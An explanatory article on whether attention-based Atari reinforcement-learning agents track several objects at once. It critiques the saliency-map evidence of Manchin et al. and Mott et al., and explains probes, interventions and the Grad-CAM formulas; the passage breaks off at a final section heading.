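# Do attention-based game agents track several objects at once? What attention maps and behavioural tests can show

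## What it means for a game-playing agent to track several objects

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from reward. In video-game research the agent is usually a neural network that receives the picture on the screen, chooses a joystick action, and collects a reward when the score goes up. Some of these networks contain attention modules, which weight certain parts of the picture more heavily than others. In *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019) published pictures of such agents in which the highlighted areas fall on several enemies at once, and concluded that attention had improved the agents' ability to track multiple targets. Whether such pictures can support that conclusion depends on what tracking means and on what else could have produced them.

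### How an agent learns a game

The network is never told that the screen contains objects. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their network the video, the reward, the signal that a game had ended and the list of possible actions, and used the same network design for all seven games. Training adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and any information the trained network holds about an enemy's position is a by-product of this process.

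The agent learns a policy, which gives a probability to each action in each situation, and a value, which estimates the reward still to come. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write future reward as the sum G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the present step and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a point scored a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now. Many agents compute both the policy and the value from the same network, but an object can affect one without affecting the other. When Ms. Pac-Man is cornered and every move loses, the ghost in front of her lowers the value but doesn't affect the choice of action.

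Most game agents process the screen with a convolutional network. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid recording how strongly one local pattern occurred at each place. In the network of Mnih and colleagues, sixteen filters turn a picture of 84 by 84 pixels into a grid of 20 by 20 places, and thirty-two further filters reduce that to 9 by 9. A ghost still has a rough location on this grid. Each of the 256 units in the next layer draws on the whole grid, and from there on nobody can tell by inspection which object a given number belongs to.

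A single frame shows where a ghost is but not where it is heading. The common remedy is a frame stack, in which the agent receives the last few frames together, usually four, which shows the direction of motion. The alternative is a recurrent network, most often a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries a set of numbers from each time step to the next and can therefore retain information about an object that has left the screen. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) compared a network that received ten frames at once with a recurrent one that received them one at a time, and treated the two as alternative ways of supplying the same history.

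In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent without memory can lose track of a ghost. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that Atari 2600 games often drew an object only on every other frame and relied on the afterglow of 1970s televisions to hide the gap. Standard preprocessing merges neighbouring frames to fill these gaps. Manchin and colleagues found that this does not work properly in Ms. Pac-Man and observed ghosts that disappeared for eight frames before a fatal collision. An agent with a four-frame stack and no memory has no information about such a ghost, however good its attention module is.

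Atari games became the usual test bed after Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced *The Arcade Learning Environment*, an interface to Atari 2600 games for evaluating general-purpose agents. Machado and colleagues give three reasons for using these games: they differ enough to demand general competence, people find them challenging, and an independent party designed them, so no experimenter could tailor them to a method. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, still call the collection the primary benchmark in reinforcement learning. The games also suit studies of tracking because the console's 128 bytes of memory hold the positions of the objects on the screen. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, worked out which bytes store which quantities in 22 games. For Ms. Pac-Man they labelled 17 quantities, including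 the ghosts' positions, so a researcher can know where every ghost is at every step.

Researchers offer two kinds of map as evidence of tracking. An attention map shows how much weight a module inside the agent gives to each place in the image while the agent is choosing its action. An agent may have several such modules side by side, called attention heads, each with its own map. Researchers produce a saliency map outside the agent's own processing, by calculating how strongly each part of the input affects a trained network's output, and they can do this whether or not the network has attention modules.

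### Highlighted, encoded, used

An agent tracks several objects if it keeps separate, updated information about each object's position and its actions depend on that information. A network that computes only the average position of two ghosts does not track both, because the average stays the same when one ghost moves left and the other moves equally far right. A network that registers only the distance to the nearest ghost does not track both either.

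Suppose Ms. Pac-Man reaches a junction with corridors leading left, right and down. A red ghost is approaching from the left and a pink one from the right. The agent goes down, even though the left and right corridors hold more dots. Someone who says the agent "sees both ghosts" may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that a map highlights both ghosts, which describes only the picture. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), who measure saliency object by object in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state that such measurements alone cannot establish whether the policy uses the highlighted features. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn more generally that saliency methods can produce compelling structure that is only weakly tied to the computation it is supposed to explain.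 Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, also point out that saliency maps made by disturbing the input cannot reveal a decision based on something absent from the frame. A Ms. Pac-Man player should act on such absences, for example when a corridor is empty.

A different claim is that the network encodes both positions, meaning that its internal activations contain them. The standard test is a probe, a simple model trained to read a quantity, such as the pink ghost's horizontal coordinate, from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new frames, the information is present. But even an untrained network can pass this test, because the screen contains the objects' positions and the network preserves much of that information. Anand and colleagues used a convolutional network with random weights as one of their comparisons.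 In Breakout, probes on this network scored 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.17 for always guessing the most common answer.

To track both objects, the agent must use both positions, so changing the pink ghost's position should change the probabilities of the agent's actions accordingly. Probing cannot show whether the agent uses this information, because information can be present in the activations without affecting later computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, notes that activations may hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. A deliberate change of this kind to the pixels, the game state or the activations is called an intervention.

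A good probe score does not prove that a network uses the information the probe recovers, and a poor score does not prove that the component probed is unimportant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image networks that count objects. It copies activations from the processing of one image into that of another and checks whether the count changes. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the network assigned to the objects, but swapping those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. These networks do not play games, and the size of the mismatch between probe scores and swap effects may well differ in an agent.

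### What else could explain the same behaviour

A high score alone does not show that an agent tracks objects. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on simplified versions of their own games and found large drops in performance, which people did not show. They attribute the drops to shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with the right action in training but fail once the game changes. Delfosse and colleagues report the same brittleness in their own versions of 15 Atari games. In several of these games, agents failed when only the objects' appearance changed.

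In the junction example, a researcher could pause the game, move one ghost to a distant corner, leave the other where it is, and compare the agent's policy before and after the move. If the agent is tracking both ghosts, its policy should change in a different pattern from those predicted by four rival explanations.

| How the agent chooses | Only the pink ghost moves away | Only the red ghost moves away |
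|---|---|---|
| It tracks both ghosts | Right becomes more likely; left stays unlikely | Left becomes more likely; right stays unlikely |
| It follows the red ghost, which predicts the pink one | No change | Left and right both change, though the pink ghost is where it was |
| It replays a memorised sequence | No change, or a change unrelated to the ghost's new place | The same |
| It reacts to fixed places | A change only if the ghost leaves or enters such a place | The same |
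| It switches between ghosts, one at a time | A change only if the pink ghost is the one in use | A change only if the red ghost is the one in use |

The result of an intervention can depend on how it is made. If the ghost is moved only in the newest frame, a four-frame stack shows it jumping across the maze, and an LSTM may still store its old position. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) prefer to change the game's state and let the game render the screen, because editing pixels can produce a screen the game would never generate. The move must also be one that ought to affect the policy. If a ghost moves from one remote corner to another and the policy stays the same, that is not evidence against tracking.

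In Ms. Pac-Man, one ghost's position may predict the others' because the ghosts respond to a common cause. *Ensemble Framework for Real-time Decision Making* (2017) describes a version in which three of the ghosts decide where to go partly by the direction Ms. Pac-Man is facing, so one turn can redirect all three. The red ghost's position then carries information about the pink one's, much as the position of the computer's paddle in Pong indicates the height of the ball. An attention map may highlight both ghosts even if the agent relies on only one, since a filter that responds to ghost shapes responds to each of them. Moving only one ghost is not enough to test for this, because nobody knows beforehand which ghost the agent uses to predict the others. A researcher who happened to move the red ghost might see a strong effect and wrongly conclude that the agent tracks several ghosts.

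A program can score well in some emulated Atari games by memorising sequences of actions. Arcade Ms. Pac-Man had random ghost behaviour to stop players learning fixed patterns, but the Atari console had no source of randomness. Machado and colleagues report that in almost all the emulated games, the same actions from the start always lead to the same outcome. They tested a program called the Brute, which stores the action sequences it has tried and mostly repeats the best one, without learning anything general about what is on the screen. In Space Invaders the Brute averaged 1,432 points, against 673 for a deep Q-network (DQN), a type of agent introduced by Mnih and colleagues. The researchers then added "sticky actions", a 25 per cent chance at each step that the emulator repeats the previous action. The Brute's average fell to 148, while the DQN's barely changed, at 687. Starting each game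 with a random number of idle steps is a weaker precaution that stops only the simplest memorisation, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under it. These results don't show that attention agents memorise, but a good score in the unmodified emulator doesn't rule it out.

Mott and colleagues inferred from attention maps that their agents reacted to objects reaching fixed places. They call these places "trip wires", spots of attention where an object's arrival triggers a particular action. In Space Invaders, two such spots sit on either side of the player's ship, and when a bullet crosses one, the ship moves the other way. These spots travel with the ship, so "fixed" can mean fixed relative to the player. An agent with two trip wires could avoid two ghosts without having any information about either until it arrived. Moving a ghost along its corridor in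 small steps would distinguish this from tracking. With a trip wire, the policy changes abruptly at one point and stays the same everywhere else, whichever ghost crosses. If the agent is tracking, the ghost's position should affect the policy throughout the stretch where it bears on the best move.

Switching is the hardest of the four to exclude. The emulator produces 60 frames a second, and agents commonly choose an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second. An agent that used the red ghost's position for one decision and the pink ghost's for the next would return to each within about an eighth of a second, fast enough to correct most mistakes before losing a life. Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty in studying people who follow several moving dots. How an agent can switch depends on its design. A network with a frame stack and no memory cannot keep count of turns, so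 something in the picture has to trigger the switch, such as a different ghost becoming the nearest. An LSTM can store which ghost comes next. It can also take in one ghost per step while retaining the other's position, and if both positions then affect each action, the agent is tracking both ghosts even though it samples them in turn.

Averages over many frames can't distinguish an agent that switches between ghosts from one that uses both at once, because each ghost matters some of the time and the totals come out the same. The researcher has to compare copies of a single instant, moving the red ghost in one and the pink ghost in another, while keeping the earlier frames and the agent's memory the same. The determinism that makes memorisation possible also makes this test practical, since replaying the same actions returns the game to the same junction as often as needed.

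## The 2019 claim that self-attention agents follow several enemies

Manchin and colleagues added a self-attention module to a standard Atari network, compared the modified network's scores with the original's, and drew heat maps for the trained agents. They concluded from the maps that the agents "use multiple simultaneous foci of attention" and can attend to the place where a flickering enemy was last visible. They did not compare altered copies of a single moment in a game.

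*Multi-focus Attention Network for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Lee and Zhang, 2017) had tried the idea of several foci two years earlier. Its network ran two attention layers in parallel over an image of an 8 by 8 grid, in which the player had to visit four waypoints in a fixed order. One layer learned to put most of its weight on the next waypoint, and the other on the player. The network reached a near-optimal score in 57 training epochs, compared with 95 for a network with one attention layer. The player had only one target at a time, and the targets did not move.

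### How self-attention works inside a convolutional network

The first convolutional layer produces a 20 by 20 grid, in which each place holds one number for each filter. Further convolutions combine only neighbouring places, so information about two distant ghosts comes together only over several layers. Self-attention lets every place draw on every other place in one step. Manchin and colleagues took their module from *Non-local Neural Networks* (2017) by Wang, Girshick and colleagues, who had designed it mainly for classifying videos.

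Let xᵢ be the list of numbers at place i. The module first computes a weighted sum over all places j:

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ g(xⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = exp(θ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(θ(xᵢ)·φ(xₖ))

Here θ, φ and g are linear transformations that the network learns. The product θ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ) is a single number, which is high when places i and j match by the criterion learned in training. The exponentials and the division, together called a softmax, turn these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. For three places with match scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

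The module then applies one more learned transformation, W, and adds the result to what was there before:

zᵢ = W yᵢ + xᵢ

Because of this addition, the next layer still receives the original information about each place. In the doctoral thesis *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Extraction in Complex Visual Environments*, Manchin (2022) adds that θ, φ and g each produce half as many numbers per place as the first layer has filters, and that W restores the full number.

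With 400 places, the module computes 160,000 weights for every decision. Each weight is the amount one place draws on another, and no single weight measures how much the agent as a whole attends to a ghost. Wang and colleagues illustrated such weights by choosing one place in a video and drawing arrows to the 20 places with the highest weights, but Manchin and colleagues did not publish a picture of their weights.

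They describe the module as attending over space and time, but in their agent the weights connect only places. In the video network, the module compares positions across frames as well as within them, so a weight can link a ball in one frame to the same ball in a later one. In the game agent, the first convolutional layer has already merged the four frames, so information about when a ghost was visible remains only in the pattern of filter responses at each place.

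### Six variants and ten games

The baseline was the usual convolutional network, trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Manchin and colleagues trained the baseline and six variants on ten Atari games, with three random seeds each, for 40 million time steps (160 million frames). Each game began with up to thirty idle steps. They averaged scores over the seeds and reported the highest average reached during training.

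| Version | What it changes | Ms. Pac-Man | Demon Attack | Frostbite | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO baseline | No attention module | 3,342 | 222,650 | 2,503 | 398 |
| SAN | One module after the first layer | 4,217 | 315,727 | 1,481 | 353 |
| SSAN | As SAN, with the module's output doubled | 3,351 | 294,359 | 1,552 | 389 |
| SADN | Modules after the first and second layers | 2,638 | 329,837 | 3,554 | 345 |
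| SSADN | As SADN, with both outputs doubled | 2,682 | 311,438 | 1,426 | 355 |
| PSAN | As SAN, without adding back the original input | 3,119 | 307,539 | 1,036 | 376 |
| PSADN | As SADN, without adding back the original inputs | 2,252 | 5,510 | 3,173 | 148 |

The main variant, the Self-Attending Network (SAN), beat the baseline in five of the ten games. It gained 42 per cent in Demon Attack, 34 per cent in Asterix and 26 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, but only 1.3 per cent in Freeway and 0.4 per cent in Krull. It lost 41 per cent in Frostbite, about 17 per cent in both Tutankham and Bowling, 11 per cent in Breakout and 5 per cent in Atlantis.

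Manchin and colleagues also state that attention "in one form or another" improved the score in 60 per cent of the games. They compared one baseline with the best of six variants. If the seven networks differed only by luck, the baseline would come first in about one game out of seven, and at least one variant would beat it in the other 86 per cent, so the 60 per cent figure is no evidence for attention.

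Demon Attack is the strongest result. Five of the six variants beat the baseline there by between 32 and 48 per cent, which a lucky seed is unlikely to explain. In Ms. Pac-Man, only SAN beat the baseline; SSAN matched it and the other four variants fell below it. If self-attention raised scores by letting agents follow several ghosts, one would expect more than one of the six designs to benefit in the game where ghosts matter most. The experiments also used only three seeds, and Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019) note in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* that deep reinforcement learning can give very different results when only the random seed changes.

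Even a real gain can have causes other than tracking. The module adds learned layers, and the experiment did not include a network with as many extra parameters but no attention. The module also connects distant parts of the screen early, which could help an agent judge its own position in a maze as much as it helps with enemies. Wang and colleagues replaced the softmax with simple scaling in their video networks and found that the gains remained. They concluded that the benefit came from connecting distant positions and that the attention-like weighting was not essential. *Region-based Non-local Operation for Video Classification* (2020) argues that in practice the module learns which filters to emphasise, not which places or moments. Both claims concern video classification, and nobody seems to have repeated these checks on the Atari agent.

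### What the heat maps are

The case for tracking therefore depends on the pictures. Manchin and colleagues show six frames, two each from Demon Attack, Ms. Pac-Man and Asterix, in which coloured areas cover several enemies. In another pair of Ms. Pac-Man pictures, the baseline's map marks little around the player, while SAN's map marks nearby corridors and an entrance on the far side of the maze. Manchin and colleagues interpret this difference as evidence that SAN has a better understanding of space.

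The pictures are saliency maps made by gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM* to explain the decisions of image classifiers. None of them shows the weights wᵢⱼ, whereas the maps of Mott and colleagues display the agent's own attention weights. Manchin and colleagues chose Grad-CAM because the alternative, blurring one part of the input after another, would have required too much computation with stacked frames.

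Grad-CAM starts from the score h that the network gives to the chosen action, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Let Lₖ(i, j) be the response of filter k at row i and column j of the last convolutional layer, and let Z be the number of places in that layer. The first step gives each filter one weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂h/∂Lₖ(i, j)

The derivative measures how much h would rise if the filter responded slightly more strongly at that place, and the formula averages it over the whole grid. The second step adds up the filters' responses at each place, multiplied by these weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

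M(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Lₖ(i, j))

Finally, the method stretches the grid M to the size of the screen and lays it over the frame as colour.

These formulas do not include an attention module. Selvaraju and colleagues stress that the method works on many kinds of convolutional network without changes to their design, and that it shows that networks without attention can locate objects. Manchin and colleagues also drew such a map for their baseline. A coloured patch on a ghost therefore does not show what the self-attention module is doing, even in an agent that has one.

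The averaging in the first step is a particular problem for claims about several targets, because it can make the map mark objects that don't affect the action. Suppose the last layer has 7 by 7 places, as in the network that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015 and that Manchin and colleagues adapted. One filter responds to ghosts, with a strength of 1 at the red ghost, 1 at the pink ghost and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of the chosen action's score with respect to this filter's response is 4.9 at the red ghost's place and 0 everywhere else, including at the pink ghost's place. The filter's weight is the average of these derivatives, 4.9/49 or 0.1, so the map has the value 0.1 at both ghosts even though the score depends only on the response at the red one.

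A map can also leave out an object that affected the agent's choice. In the junction example, the red ghost on the left may lower the score for going left without changing the score for going down. Going down then becomes more probable, because each action's probability depends on its score relative to the others. But the map for "down" need not mark the red ghost, because the ghost did not raise the score for going down.

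The maps also show location only roughly. Each cell of the 7 by 7 grid covers 12 by 12 pixels of the agent's 84 by 84 picture, enough to contain a ghost and part of the corridor around it. In the SAN agent, self-attention has also moved information between parts of the picture before the last layer, so a cell may be bright because of something on the other side of the maze.

Saliency maps can differ even between two outputs of the same agent. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) includes Grad-CAM maps for a Breakout agent with separate policy and value outputs. The value map clearly highlights both the ball and the paddle, while the policy map shows inverted colours around the same two objects.

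### The ghost that was no longer there

The claim about time rests on four successive frames from Ms. Pac-Man. A ghost near the bottom of the maze is visible in the second and third frames but missing from the fourth, where the attention map still marks the spot. Manchin and colleagues call this the first visualisation of temporal attention in a reinforcement learning agent, and report that only agents with self-attention showed it.

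Grad-CAM produces one map for the whole four-frame stack, and Manchin and colleagues drew it over the newest frame. The ghost is missing from that frame, but they acknowledge that the agent can still see it in the older ones. A filter that responds to a ghost in any of the four frames would produce the same mark without memory or self-attention.

Using an older frame this way still helps in a game that flickers. Manchin and colleagues suspect that merging neighbouring frames fails in Ms. Pac-Man because different ghosts blink on different frames, so at least one is always missing. Two ghosts that appear on alternate frames can look like a single ghost jumping about. An agent that combines the stacked frames can recover all the ghosts' recent positions. The attention map cannot show whether the agent also tells the ghosts apart, because the marks on it don't identify which ghost or frame caused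 them.

Other marks in the same sequence do not fall on enemies. Manchin and colleagues attribute a strong one in the top corner to a blinking bonus item that appears there, and they say the marks shift from frame to frame because the agent "constantly searches the map". Each explanation is plausible, but if a mark may stand for an enemy, a place where an enemy was, an entrance where one might appear, a bonus or a search, then almost no map could count against the claim.

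### How far the pictures support the claim

Manchin and colleagues chose the frames and do not report how often either kind of agent's map marked two or more enemies. The three games in their pictures are also the three in which SAN gained most. The researchers describe spatial awareness as common among SAN agents and absent from the baseline, but give no count. They did not remove or move an enemy to see whether the agent's action changed.

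Self-attention agents are not the only ones whose maps mark several objects at once. Weitkamp and colleagues developed the version of Grad-CAM that Manchin and colleagues followed. They applied it to agents trained with A3C, another common method, and describe no attention module in them. In the shooting game BeamRider, one map marks the player's ship, a piece of debris and an approaching enemy at once. In another sequence, the maps mark the three nearest enemies while the agent fires its ordinary laser towards one that only a torpedo can destroy, and that enemy then kills the agent. Weitkamp and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been able to tell one enemy from another.

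The BeamRider maps also show that a highlighted object may be only loosely connected to the agent's action. They strongly highlight the agent's three remaining torpedoes, even in frames where the agent chooses an action that does not fire one.

The maps of SAN and the baseline may differ more because of skill than design, since SAN was the better player in all three of the games pictured. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) compared maps from agents trained by six other algorithms with records of where people looked while playing. The better an agent scored, the more closely its map resembled human gaze, with an average correlation of 0.63 across five games. A fair comparison would need a baseline agent as skilled as SAN, perhaps one trained for longer.

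The pictures support the narrower claim that, in the frames shown, filters that on average favoured the chosen action were active at several places, some of them occupied by enemies. The network had not reduced the screen to a single object by its last convolutional layer, and older frames in the stack still influenced that layer. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the agent used more than one enemy, and the marked enemies are good candidates for an intervention. The pictures show that enemies were highlighted, but not whether the agent used each one's position.

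### What happened to the claim

Manchin and colleagues made the claim about multiple foci in the version they posted in April 2019. The abstract of the conference paper, published that December, keeps the claim about scores but omits the one about multiple foci. The reference list also no longer includes Grad-CAM. The conference paper is only eight pages long, so lack of space may be the only reason for these cuts.

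A chapter of Manchin's 2022 thesis revisits the pictures and repeats the conclusions about multiple targets, without adding counts or interventions. It also groups ten-step sequences of the network's internal activations by similarity and checks whether similar sequences go with similar actions. In Ms. Pac-Man the correspondence looked clearer for SAN than for the baseline, while in Demon Attack the actions looked noisy for both. This analysis gives evidence about how regular the agents' behaviour is, but it does not separate the influence of one ghost from another's.

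Nobody seems to have independently replicated the 2019 maps, although later researchers built other attention agents for Atari. *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (George, 2023) replaced the LSTM in Mott and colleagues' design with a transformer, a network built from self-attention layers. The new agent played well, but George judged that its attention maps did not explain its actions well enough and moved on to another design.

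Some of this later work tested attention by altering the agent's attention mask or its input. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared an agent's scores with its attention mask normal and inverted. Bramlage and Cortese (2020), in *Attention or memory?*, added a large volume of irrelevant features to the input of a self-attention agent to test how selective it was. Neither method can show whether an agent follows two enemies or one, because inverting the mask changes the weight of every object on the screen at once, and adding irrelevant features tests what an agent can ignore.

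## Agents that see the game only through attention heads

In the network of Manchin and colleagues, information about a ghost can influence the action without passing through the attention weights. Mott and colleagues built an agent in which all information from the current frame must pass through four attention heads to affect the action. Each head condenses the whole screen into one list of numbers. They argue that this design gives more assurance than other methods that the attended regions cause the agent's actions.

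### From the frame to the action

At each step the agent receives a single colour frame, 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Two convolutional layers turn it into a grid of 27 rows and 20 columns. The grid then enters a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent layer that keeps a separate memory for each place in the grid and updates it from that place and its immediate neighbours. This memory supplies the recent history that other agents get from a stack of frames. The layer outputs 128 numbers for each of the 540 places.

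The agent splits those numbers into a key of eight, which determines how much weight the place receives, and a value of 120, which carries the information used in the decision. It appends the same 64 numbers, which describe the place's position on the screen, to both the key and the value.

A second LSTM chooses the actions. A small network converts this LSTM's state from the previous step into four queries, one for each head, so the queries do not depend on the new frame. A query has 72 numbers, as many as a key with its position numbers. Head n multiplies its query qⁿ with the key K at row i and column j, number by number, and adds up the products:

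Sⁿ(i, j) = Σₗ qⁿₗ K(i, j, l)

A softmax over all places turns these match scores into the attention map:

Aⁿ(i, j) = exp(Sⁿ(i, j)) / Σᵢ′ⱼ′ exp(Sⁿ(i′, j′))

The map then supplies the weights for a sum of the values V:

aⁿ(c) = Σᵢⱼ Aⁿ(i, j) V(i, j, c)

The result, which Mott and colleagues call the head's answer, has 184 numbers. The four answers therefore contain 736 numbers, compared with 69,120 in the grid. The second LSTM uses the answers, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward to produce the policy and the value.

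The softmax runs separately for each query, so the weights in each map add up to 1 and each weight depends on the others. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Lovering, 2019) sets this out in a reimplementation of the agent, which reports no scores. Suppose a query matches ghosts with a score of 8 and everything else with a score of 0. If there are two ghosts on the screen, each gets a weight of 0.46, and the remaining 0.08 is spread over the other 538 places. If a third ghost appears, the first two drop to 0.31 each, although they have not moved and are no less dangerous. The ghosts all get high weights because they match the same query, much as a filter for ghost shapes responds to each of them.

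### One head can carry two positions

The weighted sum discards the layout of the grid. Shuffling the 540 places along with their weights would leave the sum unchanged, so the agent can locate an object only if the values themselves contain its position. The 64 position numbers provide this information. Each is the product of a wave running down the screen and a wave running across it, such as cos(πu·i/h)·cos(πv·j/w), where h and w are the height and width of the grid and u and v set the frequencies. There are four cosines and four sines in each direction, which give 8 × 8 = 64 products.

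These numbers allow two kinds of query. In a "what" query, the position part is zero, so the head matches appearance wherever it occurs, and the position numbers in the answer give the location. In a "where" query, the appearance part is zero, so the head selects a fixed region, and the rest of the answer describes what is there. A query can also combine the two, for example to find enemies in the top left corner.

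Suppose a "what" query matches two identical ghosts at the same height, one at x = 0.2 and one at x = 0.8, where x runs from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The head gives half its weight to each. The vertical waves have the same value for both ghosts, so only the horizontal waves matter.

| Position channel | Left ghost (x = 0.2) | Right ghost (x = 0.8) | Average in the answer | A single ghost at x = 0.5 |
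|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(πx) | 0.809 | −0.809 | 0 | 0 |
| cos(2πx) | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.309 | −1 |

On the first channel, two ghosts at the sides look exactly like one ghost in the middle. An agent with only this channel might flee from an empty spot. The second channel distinguishes the two cases.

If the agent has both channels and the weights are equal, it can recover the two positions. Let a = cos(πx₁) and b = cos(πx₂). The first average gives a + b = 0. Because cos(2πx) = 2cos²(πx) − 1, the second gives a² + b² − 1 = 0.309. The only solution is 0.809 and −0.809, which puts the ghosts at 0.2 and 0.8. Three ghosts would also require cos(3πx). Products of vertical and horizontal waves let the agent recover positions when the ghosts are at different heights. For example, cos(πx)·cos(πy) can average 0.65 for a pair at the top left and bottom right, and −0.65 for a pair on the other diagonal.

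A head's attention-weighted average can still lose the information about which ghost is where. Suppose the left ghost is dangerous and the right one has turned blue and edible. If the values hold colour and position in separate channels and each head weights the two ghosts equally, swapping the ghosts leaves every average unchanged, and the agent can't tell which way to run. It could avoid this by using one head for each colour, or by learning value channels that combine colour with position. The equations allow both solutions, and a heat map would not show which of them, if either, the agent had learned.

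The number of objects an agent tracks need not equal the number of heads or the number of bright spots in its attention maps. One head can transmit two positions, and two heads can attend to the same object. The LSTM may receive two spots as an average and never separate them, while an object with no spot may persist in the agent's memory from an earlier step. The heads could also attend to targets in turn, since their queries change from step to step.

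### What the heads attended to

Mott and colleagues trained the agent on 57 Atari games. In most games, the attention heads focused on the player, enemies, power-ups and the score display. The score is no use for steering, but it helps the agent estimate future reward.

In the maze games Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, the bright areas run ahead of the player along possible routes. When a ghost is in the way, another route lights up or the player takes a different path. Mott and colleagues read this as forward planning. Much of what lights up is empty corridor, so the bright areas may well matter without marking any object.

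In Breakout, the agent uses a two-stage version of the trip wires from Space Invaders. Its attention first covers the general area of the ball. Once the ball passes a certain point, the attention narrows to a spot on the ball's path, and the paddle starts to move when the ball reaches that spot. As with the other trip wires, the agent doesn't need to follow the ball continuously.

For the racing game Enduro, Mott and colleagues coloured the maps according to whether appearance or position contributed more to each match score. One head scanned the horizon with a mixed query and switched to a "what" query when a car appeared, which it then followed. Another attended to the area in front of the player's car, mostly through a "where" query. A third attended to the player's car and the score. The first head is the best candidate for tracking in all the maps, since its weight moves with the car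 and depends on the car's appearance. If several cars are on the road, though, the map doesn't show whether the agent distinguishes them. Atrey and colleagues include both the trip wires and the "what" and "where" readings in their survey of claims researchers have drawn from such maps.

### What the scores can show

The attention agent's median score over the 57 games was 407 per cent, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human tester's score. A feedforward baseline, a deeper convolutional network without attention or memory, had a median of 285 per cent. A second baseline, which had an LSTM, reached only 45 per cent, but it seems to have failed to learn some easy games, such as Pong, where it scored 2 per cent and the other two agents both scored 118.

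The median hides some large failures. The attention agent scored 2 per cent in Battle Zone, where the feedforward baseline scored 152 per cent, and 12 per cent in Chopper Command, where the baseline scored 5,885 per cent. Two reviewers asked about such games in the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper. One reasoned that the agent should never do worse than a network without attention, because it could always spread its weight evenly. But with equal weights, each answer would be an average of the whole screen, and its position numbers would be the same in every frame. Forcing information through narrow heads makes the maps easier to interpret but can also stop the agent from learning.

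To test whether the queries matter, Mott and colleagues trained two more agents on seven games. One used the same learned queries at every step. The other had no queries and gave more weight to places with larger keys.

| Game | Queries from the LSTM | Fixed queries | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 904% | 226% | 548% |
| Asteroids | 541% | 88% | 126% |
| Berzerk | 1,154% | 285% | 334% |
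| Enduro | 275% | 275% | 275% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414% | 198% | 200% |
| Seaquest | 28% | 1,436% | 49% |
| Space Invaders | 3,513% | 1,798% | 2,395% |

The paper's text reports significant drops in six of the seven games, but the final scores show them in only five. The scores are about equal in Enduro, and the result is reversed in Seaquest. In the other five games, an agent does better when it can redirect its heads according to what has happened so far. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that queries from the LSTM both reflect the state of the game and change over time, and that the comparison does not separate these two possible reasons for the advantage. Neither reason implies that the agent follows several enemies at once, because an agent that moved one head quickly from enemy to enemy would also benefit from flexible queries, perhaps even more.

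### Cutting off the faint weights

A softmax gives every place a weight above zero, so an agent could in principle collect useful information from hundreds of places that look dark on the map. Mott and colleagues tested this by setting every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. They then ran the trained agent on four games, fifteen times with the cut-off and fifteen times without it.

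With the cut-off, the agent scored 88 per cent of its normal result in Breakout, 89 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, 98 per cent in Space Invaders and 116 per cent in Seaquest. The uncertainties range from 11 to 29 percentage points. Mott and colleagues conclude that performance does not degrade, but "broadly unchanged" is more accurate because the results are also compatible with a loss of a fifth in Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man.

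This test intervenes on the agent's computation, and it supports interpreting the dark areas as mostly unimportant. It gives less support to any interpretation of the bright ones. If a head puts 0.46 on each of two ghosts, the cut-off keeps both, and the agent plays as before whether it needs both, one or neither. The test is also weak for diffuse heads. Mott and colleagues found that some heads concentrate on a few places while others spread widely, and the cut-off removes nothing from a head whose weights are all within a factor of ten of one another.

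### The fish that was not in the game

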